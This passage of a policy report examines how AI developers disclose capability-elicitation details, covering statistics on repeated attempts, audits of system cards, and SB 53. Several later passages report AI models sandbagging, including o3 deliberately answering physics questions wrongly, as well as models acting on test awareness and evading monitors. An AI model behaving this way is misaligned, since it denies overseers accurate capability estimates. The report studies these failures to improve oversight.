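| Sampling and attempts | Both, for full credit | Both, and how they produce the score | Temperature | Attempts | Temperature |
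| Scaffold and tools | Yes | Out of scope | – | Scaffold | Scaffold |
| Inference budget | For full credit | Reasoning effort only | – | Tokens, time and cost | Token limit |
| Evaluation fine-tuning | Yes; data for full credit | – | – | – | – |
| Staff time | Only for getting past safeguards | – | – | – | – |
| Checks on failed runs | Refusals | Faults and refusals | Human checks on automatic scoring | Common bugs | – |
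| Dropped approaches | – | Yes, in the records | – | – | – |
| Rule for stopping | – | – | – | For each task only | – |

The standards agree most on the model, the prompts and the sampling settings, which are also the easiest details to extract from a finished test. They give the least coverage to how much effort the testers made and why they stopped, a gap that a developer with a reason to under-test could exploit. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left such decisions out of their software. They argue that evaluators won't adopt a tool that requires details no one has published, and that these details belong in a separate system of preregistration, in which testers file their plans in advance. That is a good reason to keep a voluntary tool short, but it has less force for a legal duty, which does not depend on developers volunteering.

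### The 5% score with the items filled in

Suppose the developer from the running example, whose model solved five of 100 hacking tasks, now reports every item. The entries below are invented.

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | A copy of the released model, with its content filters off and further training to reduce refusals |
| Prompts | One prompt, which the testers chose from 12 versions using 25 separate practice tasks; full text attached |
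| Sampling and attempts | Temperature 1, highest reasoning effort, one attempt per task |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | A plain public scaffold with a command line and a network scanner; no internet access |
| Inference budget | 2 million tokens per task; on a random sample of 20 tasks, a limit of 10 million raised the number solved from one to four |
| Evaluation fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of hacking requests with helpful answers; 60 hours on one AI chip; no change in the score on a general programming test |
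| Staff time | Two engineers for ten working days |
| Checks on failed runs | Of 95 failures, 41 reached the token limit, 40 ended in a wrong answer or dead end, eight were refusals and six were software faults |
| Dropped approaches | A scaffold that keeps notes solved seven of the 25 practice tasks, against two for the plain scaffold; the testers dropped it because it often crashed |
| Rule for stopping | The plan was to stop after three changes in a row brought no improvement; the testers actually stopped on the tenth day because of the launch |

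The refusals and software faults made little difference. Without those 14 tasks, the model solved five of 86, or 5.8%. The token limit mattered more, since it ended 41 of the 95 failed runs, and the larger budget produced four successes in the sample of 20. That result is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 42%, but it gives readers good reason to think that 5% is too low.

The dropped scaffold is the most damaging entry. It solved 28% of the practice tasks even though it often crashed, while the plain scaffold solved 8%. A few more days of repairs might have produced a much higher score on the 100 tasks, and an attacker with no launch date to meet would have time to make them. The developer could probably have fully met STREAM's three elicitation criteria without mentioning this scaffold, because they cover the methods behind the reported result. Whether the ablation criterion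 would have covered it depends on whether the developer counted the practice runs as an alternative test or as preparation.

With this disclosure, the developer can still say that the model solved 5% of the tasks in a plain scaffold with 2 million tokens, but it can no longer conclude from that figure that the model poses little threat to real networks. The developer already had everything in the table when the engineers stopped work, except for the results of the larger-budget runs on 20 tasks, the programming test and the sorting of the failures.

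## Could summary statistics stand in for full prompts and recipes?

Summary statistics could expose most weak tests, but they can't prove that a test was good. In the filled-in disclosure of the 5% score, the most damaging entries were numbers about the token limit and the dropped scaffold. Readers could have learned these without seeing the prompt, the scaffold's code or the fine-tuning data.

A developer that wants to keep its full prompts and recipes private, for commercial or security reasons, could instead publish how much effort it made and how scores changed with that effort. Some researchers want such figures for scientific reasons, whether or not anything is secret. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety. Brown proposed plotting performance against computing power and updating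 companies' safety frameworks to account for heavy use of it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has the same chance p of completing a task on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 64%. Two developers could therefore report 2% and 64% for the same model if one reported the success rate per attempt and the other reported the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

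*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that a test's many-attempt score is the average, across tasks, of the chance of solving each task within that many attempts. The score therefore depends on how much the chances of success vary from task to task, which a single-attempt average doesn't show. All four models in this table solve 10% of tasks on one attempt.

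| Chance of success on each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 41% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| Varies smoothly between tasks, averaging 10% | 10% | 35% | 52% | 90% |
| 19% on about 53% of tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 34% | 46% | 53% |
| 100% on a tenth of tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two middle rows use formulas from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theory paper from the company Bud Ecosystem. The paper constructs the two cases to have the same average and the same correlation between attempts. After five attempts their scores are too close for a real test to distinguish, but after 100 they differ by 37 points. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for a given average, uneven difficulty always lowers the many-attempt score. A reader who puts a published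 average into the formula therefore gets the highest score that repeating the same method could produce, which may be far above the real score.

A developer can remove most of this guesswork by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task, with the tasks numbered rather than named. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the standard estimate of its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, two successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 78% for five attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses this estimate. It recommends reporting the estimate for several values of k because training can raise a model's one-attempt score while lowering its many-attempt score.

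*Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, reports summary statistics of roughly this kind. In one setting, a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. Opus completed 17 at least once and six of those every time. On these figures, an attacker who can retry without penalty would prefer Gemini, and one with a single chance would probably prefer Opus. With 25 tasks, a difference of two could easily be luck, but the difference in reliability is harder to dismiss as luck.

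Reporting the number of attempts matters most when the score is zero. If a model fails a task in all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried 30 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers need 299 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 1%, and even then the result applies only to the prompts and scaffold they used.

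### Who picks the best answer?

"Best of five" can mean two things. Testers may count a task as solved if any of five answers matches the answer key, which measures whether the model can produce a right answer. Or they may choose one answer without the key, for instance by majority vote, and grade only that one, which measures whether a user would end up with a right answer.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 20% of attempts, the same wrong answer in 40%, and various other answers in the rest. In ten attempts, the right answer appears at least once 89% of the time. But a majority vote tends to return the common wrong answer, and more attempts make that outcome more likely. Bay and Yearick call the difference between the two scores the identifiability gap.

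An AI model can also choose among the answers in place of a vote. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that this could recover much of the gap on some benchmarks. Because only some attackers can check an answer before acting on it, a developer should give both scores or explain why it chose one. In one sentence, the sample report by McCaslin and colleagues states that the testers generated five responses and kept the highest-scoring one, which makes clear that they graded the responses before choosing.

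### Curves of score against effort

An effort curve plots the score against a measure of effort, such as tokens, attempts or working time. When a curve is still rising at the end of a test, McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise by subtracting the score at half the token limit from the score at the full limit and dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3. The result is the number of points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the trend continued. A model that scores 22% at 25 million tokens and 25% at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. A developer can publish that figure without revealing anything about its method.

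Readers also need to know the height of the curve, because a developer that reports only a flat curve could be describing a model that stalls early or one that completes most of the task. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and an attack on an industrial control system, and found no plateau as the computing budget grew. When McFadyen and colleagues looked at five models on the corporate network, however, the curves for the oldest and the newest leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

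Even without a curve, a reader can sometimes suspect that a token budget was too small. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any AI agent had needed to solve the task with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the human time, with a lot of variation, and an hour of human work typically took an agent millions of tokens. If a developer's tasks take a skilled person ten hours and its budget was 2 million tokens, many of the failures are probably very weak evidence that the model can't do the tasks. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks.

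Developers would save money if they could predict results after many attempts from results after only a few. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) fitted a simple formula to the share of problems solved as the number of attempts grew. The formula fit well on some benchmarks but noticeably worse on a set of formal mathematics problems. AISI lists such forecasting as an open question. The middle rows of the table above are a reason for caution, since two models with the same results after five attempts can differ widely after more.

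Another useful curve would show a developer's best score on practice tasks after each new prompt or scaffold. Machine learning researchers already draw similar "tuning curves", which show the best result found so far against the number of settings tried, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides a way to put margins of error on them. If the last version set a new record, the testers probably stopped too early, but if the last eight versions added nothing, they had probably got what they could from that kind of change. The curve would be a rough guide, because the published margins of error assume that people try settings at random, whereas testers learn from one attempt to the next.

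### Ablation tables

The invented scores in STREAM that rise from 47.3% to 63.7% come from this ablation table by McCaslin and colleagues.

| Scaffolding | Token and time limit | Scoring | Mean score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Mean of five runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) |
| Additional | Standard | Mean of five runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) |
| Additional | Extended | Best of five | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) |

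The additional scaffolding may have had no effect. If the two sets of runs are independent, the 5.3-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Comparing the results question by question would probably narrow that margin, if both rows used the same questions.

The developer could separate the two changes in the last row without running anything more. It could calculate a best-of-five score from its five existing runs under the standard limit, and a mean score from its five existing answers per question under the extended limit. Those two extra rows would show readers how much of the change in score came from the extended limit and how much from picking the best answer.

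Ablation tables reveal slightly more about the method than curves do, because each row needs a label describing what changed. But a label like "with a note-taking tool" gives much less detail than the tool's code would.

### Refusals, fine-tuning compute and staff hours

The number of refusals lets readers calculate a worst case. If a model solved five of 100 tasks and refused eight, its score without refusals would be at most 13%, assuming nothing else changed. With 60 refusals, it could be as high as 65%.

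For fine-tuning, readers learn more from the scores before and after than from the computing power used, and they learn still more from results for two amounts of training data. A jump in the score when the data doubles suggests that more data would raise it further.

Staff hours are the least informative of these statistics because they measure only the developer's effort. Per-task results are probably the most informative, since readers can use them to calculate the average score, the scores over many attempts and the model's reliability. The next most informative are a curve of scores against token budget for long tasks, and a comparison of scores with different answer formats for short question-and-answer tests.

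### Two developers with the same score

Suppose two developers run the same 100 hacking tasks, and each reports that its model solved 5%. All the figures below are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5% | 5% |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
| Results by task | 5 solved, 95 failed | 5 solved all ten times, 95 never solved |
| Token limit per attempt | 2 million | 50 million |
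| Score at half the limit | 3% | 5% |
| Failed runs that reached the limit | 48 of 95 | 20 of 950 |
| Refusals | 12 tasks | None |
| Score in a second scaffold | Not tried | 4% |
| Versions of the method tried | 2 | 14, with no gain from the last eight |
| Staff time | 40 hours | 900 hours |

Developer A's score is a poor measure of what its model can do. Half of the failed runs ended because they reached the limit, and the score was rising by nearly 7 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Eliminating the refusals alone could have added another 12 successes.

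Developer B has much better evidence. Its model failed all 950 attempts at the 95 unsolved tasks, so its average success rate on them is below about 0.3% per attempt, at 95% confidence. The evidence for any single task is weaker, because ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A regulator or journalist comparing the two columns would still trust B's result far more, even though neither developer has published any of its prompts.

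### When good figures come from a poor test

Developer B could still badly misjudge what its model can do. It may have spent its 900 hours rewording prompts for a scaffold that loses the model's notes, and the second scaffold may have the same defect. The CORE-Bench team's own scaffold kept Claude Opus 4.5 from showing nearly half of what it could do, and a record of the team's hours would not have revealed this.

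A curve can also be flat because of how the test used its tokens. Extra tokens in a single run barely raised scores on HealthBench, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten runs and counted the best result, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78%. An ordinary user would not get all of that gain, because it depends on having a grader to pick the best run. Still, a developer could accurately report a flat curve and miss a large improvement from using the same tokens differently.

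The reason a run ended also matters. On four of the five benchmarks, the software stopped 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback because the model kept repeating similar answers. Few had used up their tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have produced a different curve.

A developer can test its elicitation method and report the results without publishing the method. It can run the method on an older model whose abilities outsiders already know, and report whether the result matches. It can also train a copy of a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then report how much of the ability testers recover without the password. Either check yields a percentage that gives some evidence of the quality of the work, unlike the number of hours spent on testing. A method that passes may still fail on a newer model that needs different tools.

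Developers can also select the figures that suit them. A team that tried eight scaffolds could publish only the flattest curve. It could also choose a favorable axis, since a score that gains 5 points with every doubling of the budget forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale but seems to level off on an ordinary one. A rule could prevent some of this by fixing the format, for example by requiring scores at the full budget, half of it and a tenth of it for every scaffold tried, but a developer could still leave a scaffold out.

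Padding the number of runs is even easier. A thousand runs may be 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Bay and Yearick give a formula, borrowed from survey sampling, for how many independent runs would be equally informative. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.1, the thousand runs estimate the model's average ability about as well as 170 independent ones. Counts of techniques have a similar weakness. The invented report by McCaslin and colleagues lists 47 jailbreaking techniques, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A reader of a real report with that number couldn't tell whether the testers had 47 ideas or five ideas with small variations.

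### What only the transcripts or the recipe would show

Some faults lie in the test itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which AI agents act as airline customer service staff. The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, especially where stronger models did worse. Outsiders could find that pattern in published per-task results from several models, but the researchers had to read the transcripts to learn the cause. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including wrong data, ambiguous instructions and answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy.

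Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. That is about what we would expect if the models could hardly ever pass the faulty tasks. Repeating those tasks, or using more tokens on them, would have produced very convincing evidence that the models lacked an ability they may have had.

Summary statistics can also hide deliberate failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would count against it. In a table of results, those answers would look like ignorance. Refusals can be similarly hard to count because some models stop working on a task without an explicit refusal.

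An inspector can at least use statistics to choose which transcripts to open. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests sampling runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks whose results varied widely across attempts, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and tells evaluators to keep full logs.

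Other faults are visible only in the recipe, meaning the actual prompts, scaffold code and fine-tuning data. For example, an expert reading the scaffold code may notice within an hour that it cuts off long outputs, which someone who sees only the scores may never discover.

| Possible fault | What summary statistics can show | What else an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit too low | A rising curve; many runs that reached the limit | Usually nothing |
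| Too few attempts | Attempts and successes per task | Usually nothing |
| Refusals | The number of open refusals | Transcripts, for silent ones |
| Fine-tuning that damaged the model | A lower score on a harmless test | The training data, to find the cause |
| Faulty tasks or grading | Tasks that strong models fail unexpectedly | Transcripts and the answer key |
| Cheating or deliberate failure | At most, an odd pattern of results | Transcripts |
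| A poorly matched scaffold | A higher score in another scaffold | The code, if every scaffold tried was poor |
| An obvious technique left out | Little | The recipe, or a list of everything tried |
| Omitted or false figures | Sometimes an inconsistency | The complete original records |

So statistics are better at discrediting a claim of safety than at confirming one. A rising curve is enough to reject Developer A's conclusion, whatever its prompts were like. Developer B's flat curve supports its conclusion only if the method was sound, and judging that requires seeing the method. When the details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues would have an independent party vouch for the work. Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them.

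## What do developers disclose now?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish long model reports that identify the versions they tested and the safeguards they switched off. Audits of the public record have found much less information on how testers elicited the models' capabilities. In spring 2025, three leading developers published reports on their chemical and biological tests, and none gave even a minimum description of elicitation for any test. Those reports are well over a year old, so the finding may no longer describe current practice.

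### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks. They chose companies that had publicly promised to test for these risks, and left out developers that had published no report on their flagship model or had written too little to grade. The sample therefore shows some of the best reporting of its time.

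For most tests, two of the three researchers separately checked every criterion and noted the passages they based their judgements on. Only one did the initial check of the Gemini report. All three then met to resolve disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising the grades. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were hardly neutral about which details matter.

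One summary of current practice takes the best mark that any of three reports earned on each STREAM criterion. By that measure, developers had at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. (STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if alternatives count once.) This scoring is generous because it combines the strongest parts of the three reports. The results for individual tests were lower.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
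|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research questions | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

No report met the other seven criteria, even in part. Three of them matter most for judging a claim of safety: an example question, the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion, and the details of elicitation. To earn partial credit on elicitation, a report had to contain every element of STREAM's minimum, so one that described the prompts and tools but left out the sampling got none. Many reports do give some basic information, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, but no account was complete enough for a reader to reconstruct the test.

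In another omission, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is rough for one test because the experts had taken a harder version. Even so, readers would get a very different idea of the risk from learning that the model is about as good as an expert than from learning that it is somewhat better than the last one.

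Developers could not have followed STREAM in spring 2025, since it came out that August. The audit also left out hacking, where token limits and the number of attempts matter most. Overall, Reed and colleagues thought reports had become more detailed over time. Developers could fill several of the gaps they found with a few sentences.

### What companies promise about elicitation

A safety framework is a company's policy for managing the most severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, several of which concern capability tests. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

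| What the framework should promise | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation thorough enough to match realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five at 0% |
| Allowance for later gains from fine-tuning, scaffolds and similar methods | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Outsiders repeating the tests | Anthropic 50%; OpenAI 25% | None above 25% |
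| Sharing results with the public, governments or others | Anthropic 77%; OpenAI and Microsoft 64% | As low as 0% |
| Letting outside testers report without interference | None | All twelve at 0% |

Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's promise of thorough elicitation at 90%, but its o3 report did not meet STREAM's minimum on elicitation for any test. Both results are possible because a company can promise thorough elicitation without promising to publish how it was done. Even Anthropic and Microsoft, which scored 75%, listed methods without giving quantities. A company whose framework commits it to "fine-tuning and scaffolding" can meet that commitment with an afternoon's work or three months' work.

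A reader also cannot tell from a framework whether the company followed it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Their scores for Anthropic apply to its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Some developers have made no such promises. Six companies that pledged at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish a framework had not done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework. This is a serious gap because all four companies have released model weights, which a developer cannot withdraw if someone later finds a capability the developer missed. A company without a framework may still report its tests when it releases a model, but it has given outsiders no standard for judging that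 report.

### Public records beyond the model reports

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures corporate openness in general. Its team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, seven of which prepared their own submissions. The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and without IBM the average would be about 36. The previous average was 58, but some of the drop may come from the new indicators designed for 2025. The index is therefore better evidence of differences between companies than of a decline in openness. IBM's score suggests that a developer can disclose far more than its rivals do and stay in business, though IBM does not compete at the frontier and may have less to lose.

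The database behind *Evaluation Cards* allows a more direct comparison, because it contains 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider reported results. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each entry recorded basic settings such as temperature and the token limit. Developers' entries recorded none of these settings, while outsiders' entries recorded only 16.6% of them on average.

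Across the whole database, 95.6% of results lacked the token limit and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For agentic benchmarks, the software also checks for the evaluation's plan and limits, and it found neither for any result. Readers also have to rely on the developer's word more often for agentic benchmarks, where the developer alone reported 15.1% of results, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

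The software draws on leaderboards, common testing tools and contributions from volunteers. It may miss a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a long model report, so the figure of zero probably understates how much developers disclose. Most of the benchmarks also measure ordinary skills rather than dangerous ones. Still, in 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether these differences arose because a tester made a mistake or because the testers ran different tests.

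### How academics compare

Academic researchers are not much better at disclosure. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the full texts it examined, only 18.4% gave the date of the test, which a reader may need to work out which version of a product the researchers used. Of the papers on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether the reasoning mode was on. In abstracts, which are all that many people read, the figure was 2.2%.

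Whether reasoning was on is one of the simplest elicitation details to report. If four in five papers omit it, a developer that states its reasoning effort, token limit and number of attempts would be disclosing much more than most academic papers do. It would be unfair to single out AI companies for thin reporting.

The academic norm is a low standard, though, and falling short of it has different consequences for academics and developers. If a study of legal questions underestimates a model, its readers may underestimate AI for a while, but a developer that underestimates its own model's ability to attack networks may release it with too few safeguards. The developer also has the complete logs and early access to the model, whereas an academic may be testing a commercial product whose settings the company keeps hidden.

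Academic papers can greatly underestimate what AI models can do. The median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best available at the time on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, roughly 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor do not think better habits will spread on their own, so they propose a 13-item checklist and want journal editors to enforce it and funders to require it for grants. Medical journals already have several checklists for studies of AI, but Gringras and Salahshoor found none that fits the most common kind of capability test, in which researchers try a named model on a practical task.

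### Model reports from autumn 2026

Current reports are much better on one item in STREAM, the version tested and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic notes which configuration it used in each test and says the results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. This addresses the common worry that a developer tested an early, weaker version.

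Anthropic's description of the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 is unclear. In explaining its tests, Anthropic writes that Mythos "has no safeguards and reflects the model's underlying capabilities". Elsewhere it describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards", and it reports that Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos most likely lacks some of the external filters but keeps the refusals it learned in training. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version with neither. A low score from Mythos would therefore be weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than the same score from the helpful-only version.

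Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version of the model could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the model was working on simulated people. Because Anthropic disclosed the version, the result and its reasons for discounting the result, readers can dispute its conclusion. They may argue, for example, that a model that reaches the ceiling of a test should count as having the capability.

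The card also compares Claude with other companies' models, and Anthropic generally took the other models' scores from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. Differences between the scores may therefore reflect differences in elicitation as well as in the models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an effort curve for safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI tested how well Astra resists jailbreaks by using automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. It reported how the success rate changed with the number of attempts an attacker was allowed. Astra passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional filters that protect the public product. A developer could report dangerous capabilities in the same form.

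The card also has a public change log. On 22 September, 19 days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench because it had misconfigured the original tests. Readers could not have found that error from the scores. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, which shows that a well-funded team can get a setting wrong on a familiar benchmark.

Its successor came out on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This makes it easier to see which results the decision depended on, and so which most need a full account of how capabilities were elicited.

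Outside testers have also published details. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the variants SecureBio received, all built on the same underlying model. One had the system's biological filters turned off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protections of the public product. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

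Those dates matter because the model changed in the meantime. An early variant without the filters rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. A reader who knew only that SecureBio had tested "GPT-6.2 Astra" could not tell which behaviour the results described. The table compares the conditions of the three sets of autumn tests.

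| Tests | Version | Safeguards | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5.1 models | Final snapshots unless stated otherwise | Fable, Mythos or helpful-only, depending on the test | Mostly in-house, with some outside testers |
| OpenAI, jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra | The main model | Production filters off | Results shown by number of attacks |
| SecureBio, biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | One underlying model in several variants, later updated | Filters off, no biological safeguards, or full protections | 18 days from first access to final report |

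Reed and colleagues graded Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. That grade does not cover Google's 2026 reports, just as the o3 grade does not cover Astra.

How long a model may work has also become a more important detail. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

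### Critics and developers

Recent criticism focuses on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model had recognised a test and let this influence a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a writer using the name cheema (2026) credits the company with measuring this. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers don't know how much to discount the results.

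Those audits test the model's conduct, and a model that recognises such a test may behave better than usual. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capability may instead perform worse than it can, which also makes it look safer. The natural remedy is an ablation, in which testers remove the clues that reveal the test, or suppress the model's awareness of them, and report the scores with and without this change.

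In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) raises the same worry about OpenAI's biology results. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level tests fell slightly, and wonders whether the model recognised the tests and held back. Mowshowitz doubts that the model belongs at Critical but is not confident about this. A small drop could equally come from chance, more refusals or a scaffold that suits the new model less well. Repeated runs, a count of refusals and a second scaffold would help distinguish these explanations from deliberate underperformance.

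Developers acknowledge much of this. OpenAI says that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being detected. It adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. After publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

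Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances of sandbagging". That is some reassurance, but in the same card Anthropic ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, lists as one limitation the possibility that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

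These admissions make the reports more honest, but they don't replace an account of the testing. A developer could give the same general warning that a score may be too low whether it spent two days or two months on elicitation.

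## What do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require about testing?

Both laws require the largest developers to publish a general policy on testing for catastrophic risk and to summarise the results for each new model. Neither requires developers to report how they elicited a model's capabilities. New York's original 2025 version was stricter and would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. In March 2026 the state replaced it with a text that closely follows California's. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

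### California's framework and transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

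Section 22757.12 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. Several concern testing, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them, and uses third parties to assess the risks. A developer could probably cover elicitation by writing that it uses fine-tuning and scaffolding where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found that even two of the better frameworks from 2025 listed methods without giving quantities.

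The developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company that promised to allow at least 50 million tokens for every hacking task and then tested a model with 2 million would have broken the law. A company that promised only "adequate" elicitation would be much harder to catch, so companies' lawyers have a good reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

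When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps the developer took to follow its framework. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses.

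The statute doesn't define "summaries". A developer could probably comply with one paragraph stating that it tested the model for hacking and weapons capabilities, that the model stayed below the company's thresholds, and that an outside firm ran some of the tests. The developer would not have to publish the 5% score from the running example, let alone the token limit used in that test.

SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practices. A developer could do this by following STREAM. The clause weakens any argument that "summaries" already include elicitation details, because lawmakers who thought so would have had little reason to add it. Making this voluntary also seems inconsistent with the bill's opening findings, where the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

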